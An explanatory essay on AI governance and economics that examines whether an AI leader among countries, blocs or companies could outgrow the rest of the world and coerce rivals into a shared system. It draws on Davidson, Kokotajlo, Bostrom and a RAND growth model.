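# How an AI leader could force rivals into a shared system: wealth, coercion and the checks on concentrated power

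## What would it mean for an AI leader to force others into a shared system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day make a single country, bloc or company far richer and more capable than everyone else. Researchers in AI governance, economics and international relations have asked what such a leader could do with its position. It might draw the others, the followers, into a shared system, meaning a common set of rules, technology or institutions that the leader largely designed and that members cannot easily leave. Some people fear this as a form of domination. Others think the world may need such a system because separate states find it hard to stop an arms race on their own. Both views rely on the same claims about how a lead in AI turns into control over other people, and most of those claims are still untested.

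### The AI in question

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition concerns effects, so a system could meet it and still be bad at many things people do well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, uses the term differently. He reserves it for general systems, but they need only have the potential to profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security.

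Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the political problems of very fast AI progress, borrows a more exact standard: performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

AI research is intellectual work, so AGI could do that too. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that each advance hastens the next. According to the same paper, research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI's contribution is no longer negligible, total research effort grows faster too, and the paper concludes that a century of technological progress could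 happen in less than ten years. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and drug development less, because it has to wait for slow experiments. Politics might hardly speed up at all. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and a government might have a similar amount of time to answer an offer from an AI leader.

People disagree about whether the best AI systems of late 2026 already count as AGI, but these systems do take part in AI research. The AI company Anthropic says that its model Claude now leads about a quarter of the work of building its successors, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (September 2026). Humans supervise this work, and the estimate relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google,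 make the strongest systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first at the end of September, with 58 points, on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, according to the firm's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. China is the nearest rival, and its companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Xiaomi claims 46.3 points on the same index for its best open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026).

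### From a lead in AI to a system that members cannot leave

The argument that a leader could force others into its system has five steps:

1. One party gets ahead in AI and stays ahead.
2. Its economy outgrows the others, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in wealth.
3. Its wealth, and the dependence of others on its technology, give it leverage over them.
4. Followers enter a system that they did not choose.
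5. They lose, permanently or for a very long time, the ability to leave.

Any of these steps could fail even if the earlier ones happened. Followers might copy the technology. A very rich leader might have nothing to sell that others need, and states might accept poverty or risk a war rather than submit. Or they might join but keep enough independence to leave later. If, as an illustration, each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17%. But this calculation leaves out shortcuts. A leader with a large military advantage could impose a system without growing rich first, so the chance of reaching the last step is higher than the chance of completing all five.

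*Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a fictional account of how an AI leader could gain the power to coerce other countries. In 2029 an American company automates AI research, and competitors, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The US government fears that China's industrial base will let it overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under one classified council of officials and company executives. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated. The council now influences which countries receive AI assistance, and its executives could dictate terms to foreign governments if they needed to.

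The story shows how the parts might connect, but it is not evidence that they would. 80,000 Hours calls it very stylised, and it does not explain why competitors who were only months behind in 2029 have fallen so far back six years later. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons to expect a different outcome. The intelligence explosion might fizzle and let the laggards catch up, or commercial competition might keep strong models in many hands. It reports that no country today earns more than about a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. If the American economy tripled from a quarter of world output while all others stood still, its share would rise to one half.

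### Who the leader could be

A leading state is the simplest case to picture, but it would leave out most of the world's people. By Bostrom's figures, the United States has about 26% of world output but only 4.2% of world population. A purely American project would shut the other 95.8% out of ownership and influence, even if it stayed under democratic control at home.

A bloc starts with more people and more wealth, but some of its members may have joined under pressure from the strongest one. In that case, the bloc would already be a shared system before it brought in any rivals.

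Companies make the best AI at present, but size is one obstacle to a company becoming the leader. A discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's work, considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes 10,000 times more productive. One participant objected that the team would not need to outproduce the world, since surpassing the armed forces of the main countries might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The leading AI companies now spend many times that budget, so they would need a smaller productivity gain to reach the same output.

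Christiano's other point has held up better. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If AI research capacity quickly went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, though he thought this was not too likely.

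Host governments can restrain AI companies without resorting to confiscation. Under Bostrom's proposal, in which private companies develop AGI and investors around the world own them, the host state can still forbid a product or halt development until the company meets safety standards. A company that leads in AI would therefore probably need to partner with its government or control it.

### What the shared system could be

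The least formal kind of shared system is a technology stack, a set of chips, data centres, AI models and programs that work together and come from one supplier or a few allied ones. A country can join without signing anything. Its hospitals adopt the leader's models, then its tax office does, and after some years nobody knows how to run either without them. To leave, the country would have to replace the whole stack at once, probably with something worse.

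A payments network ties its members together differently. Banks use it to send one another payment instructions and settle debts, and a bank outside the network has trouble paying those inside it. Each bank that stays therefore makes leaving harder for the others.

Other forms would need treaties. Under a regime that monitors computing power, members would declare their large stocks of AI chips and open their data centres to inspectors, so that nobody could train a forbidden system in secret. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) mention two general methods for handling dangerous technologies, either of which could serve as a model. One is to centralise control of the technology, and the other is to watch everyone closely enough to detect and intercept a destructive use in time. In a security alliance, the leader promises protection, and the members fit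 their armed forces around the leader's or let them shrink. The treaty may allow members to leave after giving notice, but that right is of little use to a country with no defence of its own.

The most extreme form of shared system is a world government that can make and enforce laws for everyone. A leader could deprive others of most of their freedom to refuse with a much looser system, and looser systems are easier to build.

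### Four ways of bringing a rival in

Suppose a follower rates its present position at 100 and membership of the leader's system at 80, so it declines to join. The leader can pay it, threaten it, worsen its outside option (what it gets if it refuses) or use force. The invented numbers below show how these differ.

| What the leader does | Value of joining | Value of refusing | Result for the follower |
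|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 25 | 105 | 100 | Joins and gains 5 |
| Threatens damage of 30 | 80 | 70 if the leader carries out the threat, otherwise 100 | Joins if it believes the threat, and loses 20 |
| Worsens the outside option by 30 | 80 | 70 | Joins and loses 20 |
| Uses force | 80 at most | No such choice remains | Loses 20 or more |

Bostrom's investment plan is a detailed example of paying other countries. Foreign governments, including strategic rivals, could buy shares in the leading AI company, perhaps up to 20% per country. They would get profits and votes, which he hopes would give them an alternative to resentment and open hostility. The payment can carry conditions. In his illustration, anyone may buy shares with one vote each, but shares with more votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI.

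The leader has to carry out a threat only if the follower refuses, but doing so may lose it a customer or start a conflict. Followers know this and may refuse because they doubt the leader will follow through.

The leader can avoid the difficulty by worsening the follower's outside option. It goes ahead with whoever is willing, the old arrangement collapses, and the follower loses the 100 it used to have whether it joins or not. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls the ability to do this go-it-alone power. A leader can easily combine it with payment. In one version of Bostrom's plan, cooperating governments restrict competitors' access to advanced AI chips to help the chosen company get far ahead. A rival state would then be offered shares while its own AI companies became less able to compete.

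Real cases will be harder to classify than the table suggests. A leader that makes AI assistance conditional on membership is offering a benefit to a country that never had the assistance, but threatening one that has come to rely on it. Offering a benefit is not force, provided that refusing really would leave the country where it was. People will argue about whether worsening the outside option is force, because the follower signs freely in a narrow sense but still ends up with 80 where it had 100. Ordinary competition also worsens the outside option when a better product draws users away from an older network, and people do not usually call that coercion. The leader's intention probably matters, and so does whether it gave the follower any say in designing the system.

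### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

At the extreme, a leader could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other things large enough to allow complete world domination. The term doesn't imply that the leader would use it that way. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it could be worth preferring paths of development that give some actor such an advantage, for use "if necessary, to stabilize the world" when states are about to fail catastrophically at coordination.

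It is hard to tell when a leader is strong enough to force its rivals into a shared system. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and one participant in KatjaGrace's reading group thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The United States never tried, and neither participant could prove their case.

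*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the second term, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also includes a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another until everyone finds it worthwhile to comply. A payments network or an ordinary alliance falls well short of the definition. A monitoring regime might come close if its operators could stop any project anywhere.

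In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom distinguishes a singleton from rule by a few. Many people's wishes could shape a singleton's decisions, but a narrow group could also capture the singleton.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that the world will eventually form a singleton. His historical evidence is the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, but this is weak evidence for the final step to a single agency. He also describes a quicker route, in which whoever gains a decisive lead in AI uses it to stop others catching up. He warns that creating a singleton by force would be damaging and risky wherever opponents still had significant power.

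Bostrom worries that a bad singleton would leave people no way out. When one state among many goes wrong, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. A singleton has no neighbours, and if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge, it might last for ever. Bostrom also thinks a singleton formed before anyone held a decisive lead could have spread the benefits more fairly than one the winner set up afterwards.

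## Could one country, bloc or company outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead in AI becomes a lead in wealth only if the leader's economy grows faster than everyone else's for long enough. Countries have outgrown their neighbours before, but none has come to produce nearly everything. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that one country could do so after AGI, though he calls the essay speculative and tentative. He is interested in this route to a decisive strategic advantage because the leader could take it without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

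### Why a lead might widen

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If economies of 60 and 40 both grow at 2% a year, they reach about 120 and 80 after 35 years, and the larger one still has 60% of the total.

Davidson expects growth to become superexponential, meaning that its rate keeps rising, once AI can do intellectual work and robots can do physical work. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but not more workers. After AGI it could build workers too, and their output could be used to build still more. Some of them would do research, and the better technology would shorten the time output takes to double.

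To show what this does to an early lead, he gives every country the same equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate at any moment equals k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows how the economies of 60 and 40 grow with k = 1/3000.

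| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's annual growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 2% |
| 30 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 5% |
| 45 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 20% |
| 49 | 3,000 | about 115 | 96% | 100% |

In year 50 the denominator reaches zero and the equation gives the leader infinite output. In practice, the leader would run short of energy or materials first. The argument depends only on growth continuing to accelerate for a while.

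The follower in this example is on the same curve as the leader, 25 years behind. The delay stays the same, but the economy grows more and more in each 25-year period. Davidson uses a similar calculation to work out how fast growth must become. At today's growth rate of about 3%, an economy that is 50% larger than another is 14 years ahead of it. If growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times larger and produces more than 99% of the pair's combined output. He thinks that at the limits of technology, AI labour and physical infrastructure could both double within weeks.

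The equation attributes growth to size alone, which does not fit the industrial revolution well. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that India and China each had about eight times Britain's output in 1700, yet Britain outgrew both. A technological leader can therefore overtake much larger economies, and size alone is not enough for the largest economy to pull away.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

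Countries that trade share in one another's growth, so the relevant unit may be a trading bloc rather than a country. Suppose the United States has 25% of world output when superexponential growth begins, and everyone has the technology. If it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It could then do so without trade, so it can refuse any trade deal that would stop it from pulling away.

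To consider whether the United States could grow from a quarter of world output to more than half, Davidson points to Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Eight times America's 25% share would be an impossible 200%, so he instead multiplies the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 8/11 of world output, or about 73%, which he gives as about 70%. China's ratio would rise from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two thirds.

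The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the starting date, and 1500 is more than two centuries before the industrial revolution. On Maddison's figures, Britain had about 2.9% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870. If the United States raised its output relative to the rest of the world's by the same factor, its share would reach about 53%. With 1820 as the starting date, it would reach only about 38%. The early figures are also rough. Stephen Broadberry writes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's data for the years before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation". Even with all its colonies, the British Empire produced only about 24% of world output in 1870. The British precedent makes it conceivable, but hardly likely, that an AI leader would produce more than half of world output.

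A bloc would need to grow less than a single country to outproduce the rest of the world. Davidson says that the United States and its allies already have more than half of world output. His rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. Without Australia the total would be 49%, though his list leaves out other allies, such as South Korea.

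The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips pass through many steps in many countries, and a leader that cut itself off would have to rediscover, for example, everything the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson replies that the leader might accept the loss. If a break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country that had produced more than half of the world's total would still do so. An economy that doubled every year would recover from such a loss in about 19 months. The leader could also separate gradually, so that its output never fell, or use its strong position to negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss but let it pull away later.

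The reply assumes that a break would hurt both sides equally. Suppose a leader producing 60 units fell to a third of its output, while followers producing 40 kept trading among themselves and lost only half. Each side would then produce 20, so the leader would lose its majority. But the followers could lose more than the leader if they depended on its AI more than it depended on their machines.

### Can followers copy fast enough?

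Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods because they could adopt what others had already worked out. Davidson finds this objection fairly convincing, and it is the part of the argument he is least sure about.

AI has spread easily so far. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

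He expects more of this after AGI mainly because the leader would have abundant intellectual labour, but most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are elsewhere. American AI systems would earn the most by telling workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build better products, including robots. Those robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If American AI companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the gains. Even if the firms didn't, the German government could tax the output.

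The American government could forbid such deals, but each makes the United States richer in the short run. What the buyer's country learns reduces America's future share of world output, and the selling firm has no reason to take that into account. To prevent this, the government would have to block the sale or make foreign buyers pay for what their country learns as well as for the product. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He finds it easier to imagine a small group that had seized power doing it, or a bloc of the United States and its allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian states behind.

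Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. He argues that leaks and spying happen at a human pace. If the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal speed, human engineers abroad would still need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems in a data centre would replace the people who now know the secrets, and human spies could no longer get jobs that give them access.

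Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, because copiers start with extra clues. Davidson and Kokotajlo then found they were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader would have superhuman AI for some months or years, while Davidson assumed that German firms could rent American AI or use Chinese AI that was six months behind.

The advantage of a six-month lead depends on how fast the leader's economy is doubling. If it doubles every two years, the leader will be about 19% larger than a follower on the same path six months behind. If it doubles every month, the leader will be 64 times larger. A delay that would matter little in today's economy could therefore be decisive if growth is fast enough.

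Davidson agreed that Germany might well be too slow at copying if its AI were six months behind during a very fast intelligence explosion. He estimated that such a lead could be worth having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. But he expects software improvements to run out eventually. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and would have time to catch up if the build-up of robots and factories still had years to go. Kokotajlo expects the build-up to start earlier and go faster, so that the leader holds more than half of the useful physical capital before the followers have comparable AI. He also expects the leader to sabotage them in the meantime. Davidson thought sabotage was probably Kokotajlo's best argument, because a leader that kept others from powerful AI for years would have a massive advantage.

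They also disagreed about suppliers. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, so it could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hack it or hire its suppliers. Davidson doubted hacking would work, because such companies keep secrets offline and in their employees' heads. He also thought building a replacement would take many months.

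No one has seen an economy double in a month, so neither Kokotajlo nor Davidson has direct evidence. Kokotajlo's case is much stronger if the leader keeps its best AI to itself. For now, several companies compete to sell their models abroad, which is closer to what Davidson describes, but a monopoly or a government ban could change that quickly.

Kokotajlo had made an earlier version of this argument in 2019. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argued from historical analogies that a leader could gain such an advantage even if AI improved gradually, because the leading project would hoard its own inventions while using everyone else's. One critic objected that other projects sell their inventions rather than give them away, so a project that sold nothing would have less money for computing power and other people's technology, and would fall behind. Kokotajlo answered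 that investors or a rich parent company can support a project for years, and that armed forces routinely hoard technology. The critic replied that once AI was a large part of the economy, having more computing power than everyone else would take a large fraction of the world's spending, which only a coalition of states could afford. But the critic accepted that a major power could pull ahead of the others and win a war easily.

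Another critic challenged the analogies, arguing that if the Germany of 1939 were moved back to 1910, its military power would collapse because it would lose the foreign trade and transport links it relied on. This criticism applies more strongly to a secretive company than to a large state, which already has many of the other things it needs within its borders. In a later review of the post, one participant considered its main argument overturned but still thought that gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage. The more widely AI progress is spread, the harder it becomes for any one party to gain such an advantage.

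### The precedent for later splits

Davidson's last objection to his own argument is that a smaller bloc could form inside the winning bloc and outgrow the rest of it. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against anyone outgrowing anyone else.

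Davidson gives four reasons why it might not stop them. The bloc might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. A common ideology, such as support for democracy, might hold it together, or its members might use AI to make binding promises never to split. And if the winner is a single country, its government can prevent half of the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the points about ideology and government the most compelling. But a government can hold together only its own country, and he considers a bloc the most likely winner. The bloc's smaller members would have to trust the strongest one not to treat them later as the bloc treats outsiders.

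### Will growth accelerate that much?

All of this assumes superexponential growth, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. The best recent evidence of their views is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper on a survey of economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, predicted that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year.

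The researchers also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most intellectual and physical tasks by 2030, and the median economist still predicted growth of only 3.5%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, reports that the 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and that their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. At 7% growth an economy doubles in about ten years, while Davidson's argument requires it to double every couple of years, which means growth of about 41%.

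The economists gave several reasons: electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. Growth theorists add an argument about weak links. If AI instantly does nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job still takes one hour, and further improvement in AI's part won't make it faster. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research that reviews this literature, reports that in several models the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back the whole economy. But it also describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

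*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that some forecasts predict explosive growth and others only a few extra per cent over a decade largely because AI researchers anticipate AGI and economists typically do not. The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that this is only part of the explanation. It found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they differ on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how soon it will arrive. The survey closed in February 2026, and later progress in AI might have raised the 14%. That progress would not by itself change the 3.5%, since that forecast already assumes rapid progress.

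The forecasts could still be wrong. Economists have only studied economies in which people did most of the work, and a few economists take explosive growth seriously. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. If the majority is right and growth stays close to exponential, AI may still make the leader richer than the others, but its share of world output will not keep rising on its own.

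### Claiming resources in space

Davidson's second argument does not depend on growth accelerating on Earth. A leader could claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle raise output about a billionfold, if it did not run short of raw materials. Even a temporary lead might let it take nearly all the resources in the solar system.

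Davidson doubts that this could turn a modest lead into dominance. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, and the others would have good reason to resist if it tried to take more. It could take more if the first to arrive had a large advantage, or if it could convince other countries that it would respect their sovereignty. He leaves open whether either condition would hold.

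In Davidson's argument, space matters more as a way to make an existing lead permanent. Suppose one country has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it reaches the limits of what technology can do, and the others catch up. Its share then falls, unless it has already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources. It would have to hold that claim against countries with equally good technology, and whether it could is partly a military question, which Davidson leaves out.

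### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its competitors and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Once AI did most of the world's intellectual labour, a company that still held the monopoly would control nearly all of that labour.

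The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy, so it would have to start with a smaller stock that could copy itself, such as robots that build robots. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up in AI, doubling that stock every month would bring it to $512 trillion. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

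Davidson later decided that the calculation should start when the software part of the intelligence explosion ends, by which time AI would be much more capable than the first AGI. The company would still have to overtake everyone else before they caught up in AI. After that, the rest of the world would have more factories and so learn more from production, and its technology would improve faster too. The most plausible case he could construct for the company began with about $250 billion of physical capital, a six-month lead and a doubling time of one month that kept getting shorter. At a constant one-month doubling time, the company would reach only $16 trillion in six months. It would need almost eleven doublings in that time to pass $400 trillion. Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

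A company would lose less to diffusion than a country would, because it can decide as a single organisation which sales would help its competitors and refuse to make them. But its greatest difficulty is still its own government, which would have months to step in.

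## When does an early lead in AI last?

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether followers can copy a leader's technology before the leader's economy has grown far ahead of theirs. Both argued from examples and rough calculations. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the research institute RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma combines copying, investment and self-improving AI in one mathematical model to work out when the gap between leader and followers closes and when it grows.

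Sytsma calls a lead that keeps growing by itself a decisive economic advantage. The leader's better technology, wider use of AI and larger investments reinforce one another, and the income gap widens until no policy the follower could adopt would restore the balance in time to matter. Because the term refers to the direction in which the gap is moving, a country that is only slightly ahead could already have a decisive economic advantage. Bostrom's term, decisive strategic advantage, refers instead to the size of a lead.

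### The model

Sytsma divides the world into two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap (Δx) is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is. The deployment gap (Δz) is the difference in how much labour AI adds to each economy. If a bloc has one AI worker for every person, and the two are equally productive, AI has doubled the bloc's labour. The hardware gap (Δh) covers the chips, data centres and energy that AI runs on. The capital gap (Δκ) covers other productive assets, such as factories and machines.

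Every gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the blocs are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. The income gap (Δy), which is the gap in output per person, follows from three of the others:

Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)·(Δx + Δz)

Sytsma sets α, capital's share of income, at 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and AI gives it twice as much labour. If both blocs have the same capital per person, the leader earns 2.6 times as much. Its higher returns then attract investment, and once it has four times as much capital, it also earns four times as much. In half of Sytsma's simulations this adjustment happens at once, and in the other half capital builds up slowly from savings.

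Three equations of motion give the yearly change in each gap, which the dot marks:

Δẋ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Δż = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δḣ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
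| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader learns from running more AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to more deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |

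A negative λ means copying and competition close the gap. At λx = −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years. The "min" in the first equation means that the leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. The "max" in the second means that hardware slows deployment only when it is in short supply.

### Three ways for the gap to widen

The simplest way for an early lead to last is for AI to improve itself, so that the bloc with better AI also improves it faster. In the model, this means that λx is positive. At λx = 0.14, the technology gap doubles in about five years. Because the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs' technology levels, doubling it squares that ratio. A leader whose technology starts out twice as good as its rival's would have technology 4 times as good after about five years, 16 times after ten and 256 times after fifteen. Within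 the ranges in the table, any positive λx makes the income gap widen.

The gap can also widen even when copying works and λx is negative. The leader runs more AI, learns from running it, improves its technology and finds more uses for AI. Suppose copying removes 20% of both the technology gap and the deployment gap each year, while each gap adds 30% of its own size to the other. If the two gaps are equal, both grow by 10% a year, but if each adds only 10% to the other, both shrink by 10%. In general, this loop between deployment and learning widens the gaps when βρ exceeds λxλz, which is positive because both λs are negative here.

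That loop needs enough hardware to run the extra AI. When hardware is short, the leader can reinvest its income in chips and data centres, deploy more AI on them, learn from it and earn still more. If capital adjusts quickly, the gap widens when βμ exceeds λx(λh + μ). Suppose λx and λh are both −0.2. If the leader puts about 5% of its output into AI infrastructure each year (μ = 0.05), β must be above 0.6 for the gap to widen. If it puts in 10%, β need only be above 0.2. A chip shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the follower has less money to spend on scarce chips.

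Slow investment does not break these loops. When hardware is plentiful, it only delays the income gains from better technology.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows how strong most of these effects are, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time, with values chosen at random from the ranges in the table and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the gap closed in 20 to 24% of runs, and the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's in 39 to 62%. Starting from equality, that takes growth about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year for 20 years. The gap was also widening in the remaining runs, but the leader ended up only about 30% richer than the follower on average.

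Longer head starts produced more hundredfold gaps but hardly changed how many gaps closed, because whether a gap closes depends on the strength of the feedback rather than the size of the initial lead. With average values, a two-year head start would already give the leader about seven times the follower's income before any feedback or copying.

Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 (96%) of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and those runs took about ten years on average to reach it. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the loop between deployment and learning drove only two. That loop was rarely the driver even though, with these ranges, about 86% of random draws without self-improving AI satisfy its condition, βρ > λxλz. Sytsma attributes this to growing deployment soon running into the hardware limit, after which reinvestment becomes the main driver.

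The 96% depends on how often Sytsma assumed self-improving AI in the first place. He draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62% of runs. His published counts then imply roughly this division of the 4,000 runs:

| | Runs | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below a hundredfold | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With self-improving AI | 2,500 | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| Without it | 1,500 | 56% | 38% | 5% |

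These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on how often λx was positive in the runs. If it had been positive in 10% of runs instead of 62%, and nothing else had changed, only about 13% of runs would have reached a hundredfold gap. If it had been positive in 90%, about 70% would have. Sytsma chose wide ranges to explore what could happen, and he says the results are neither a forecast nor evidence that dominance is inevitable. Within this model, a reader's estimate of the danger should depend mostly on whether they expect AI to improve itself faster than others can copy it.

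Even the 78% depends on how large λx can get. Sytsma bases the top of its range on work by Daniel Eth and Davidson, which suggests that AI software improves as fast as if computing power doubled every six months. He supposes that automated research makes this four times faster, that half of software progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The leader's technology would then pull away by about 0.53 a year on the logarithmic scale. Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5 and uses it as λx. But the estimate is a fixed amount added to the gap each year, whereas the model multiplies λx by the existing gap. The two methods give the same growth only when the gap is 1, which is when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. Above that, the gap in the model grows faster than the estimate supports.

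Sytsma also keeps λx constant for 20 years, which leads to extreme results. At λx = 0.25, the middle of the positive range, a 10% lead in technology would grow more than a millionfold. This may be why lowering the threshold from a hundredfold gap to a fiftyfold one raises the share by only about one percentage point. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying got stronger as the gap grew, the gap could end up very large but finite, rather than growing forever.

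### Is AI improving itself fast enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates something close to λx. It examines when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In that situation, AI improves faster the better it already is, so a leader would improve faster than a follower with the same resources, and λx would be positive unless copying outweighed the difference.

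Their condition is that the product of three quantities must be greater than one: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, how much AI improves with better algorithms, and how much research effort grows with better AI. They put the first at about 1, since research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, and the second at about 6.5. To meet the condition, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which would make the feedback about 60% as strong as it needs to be.

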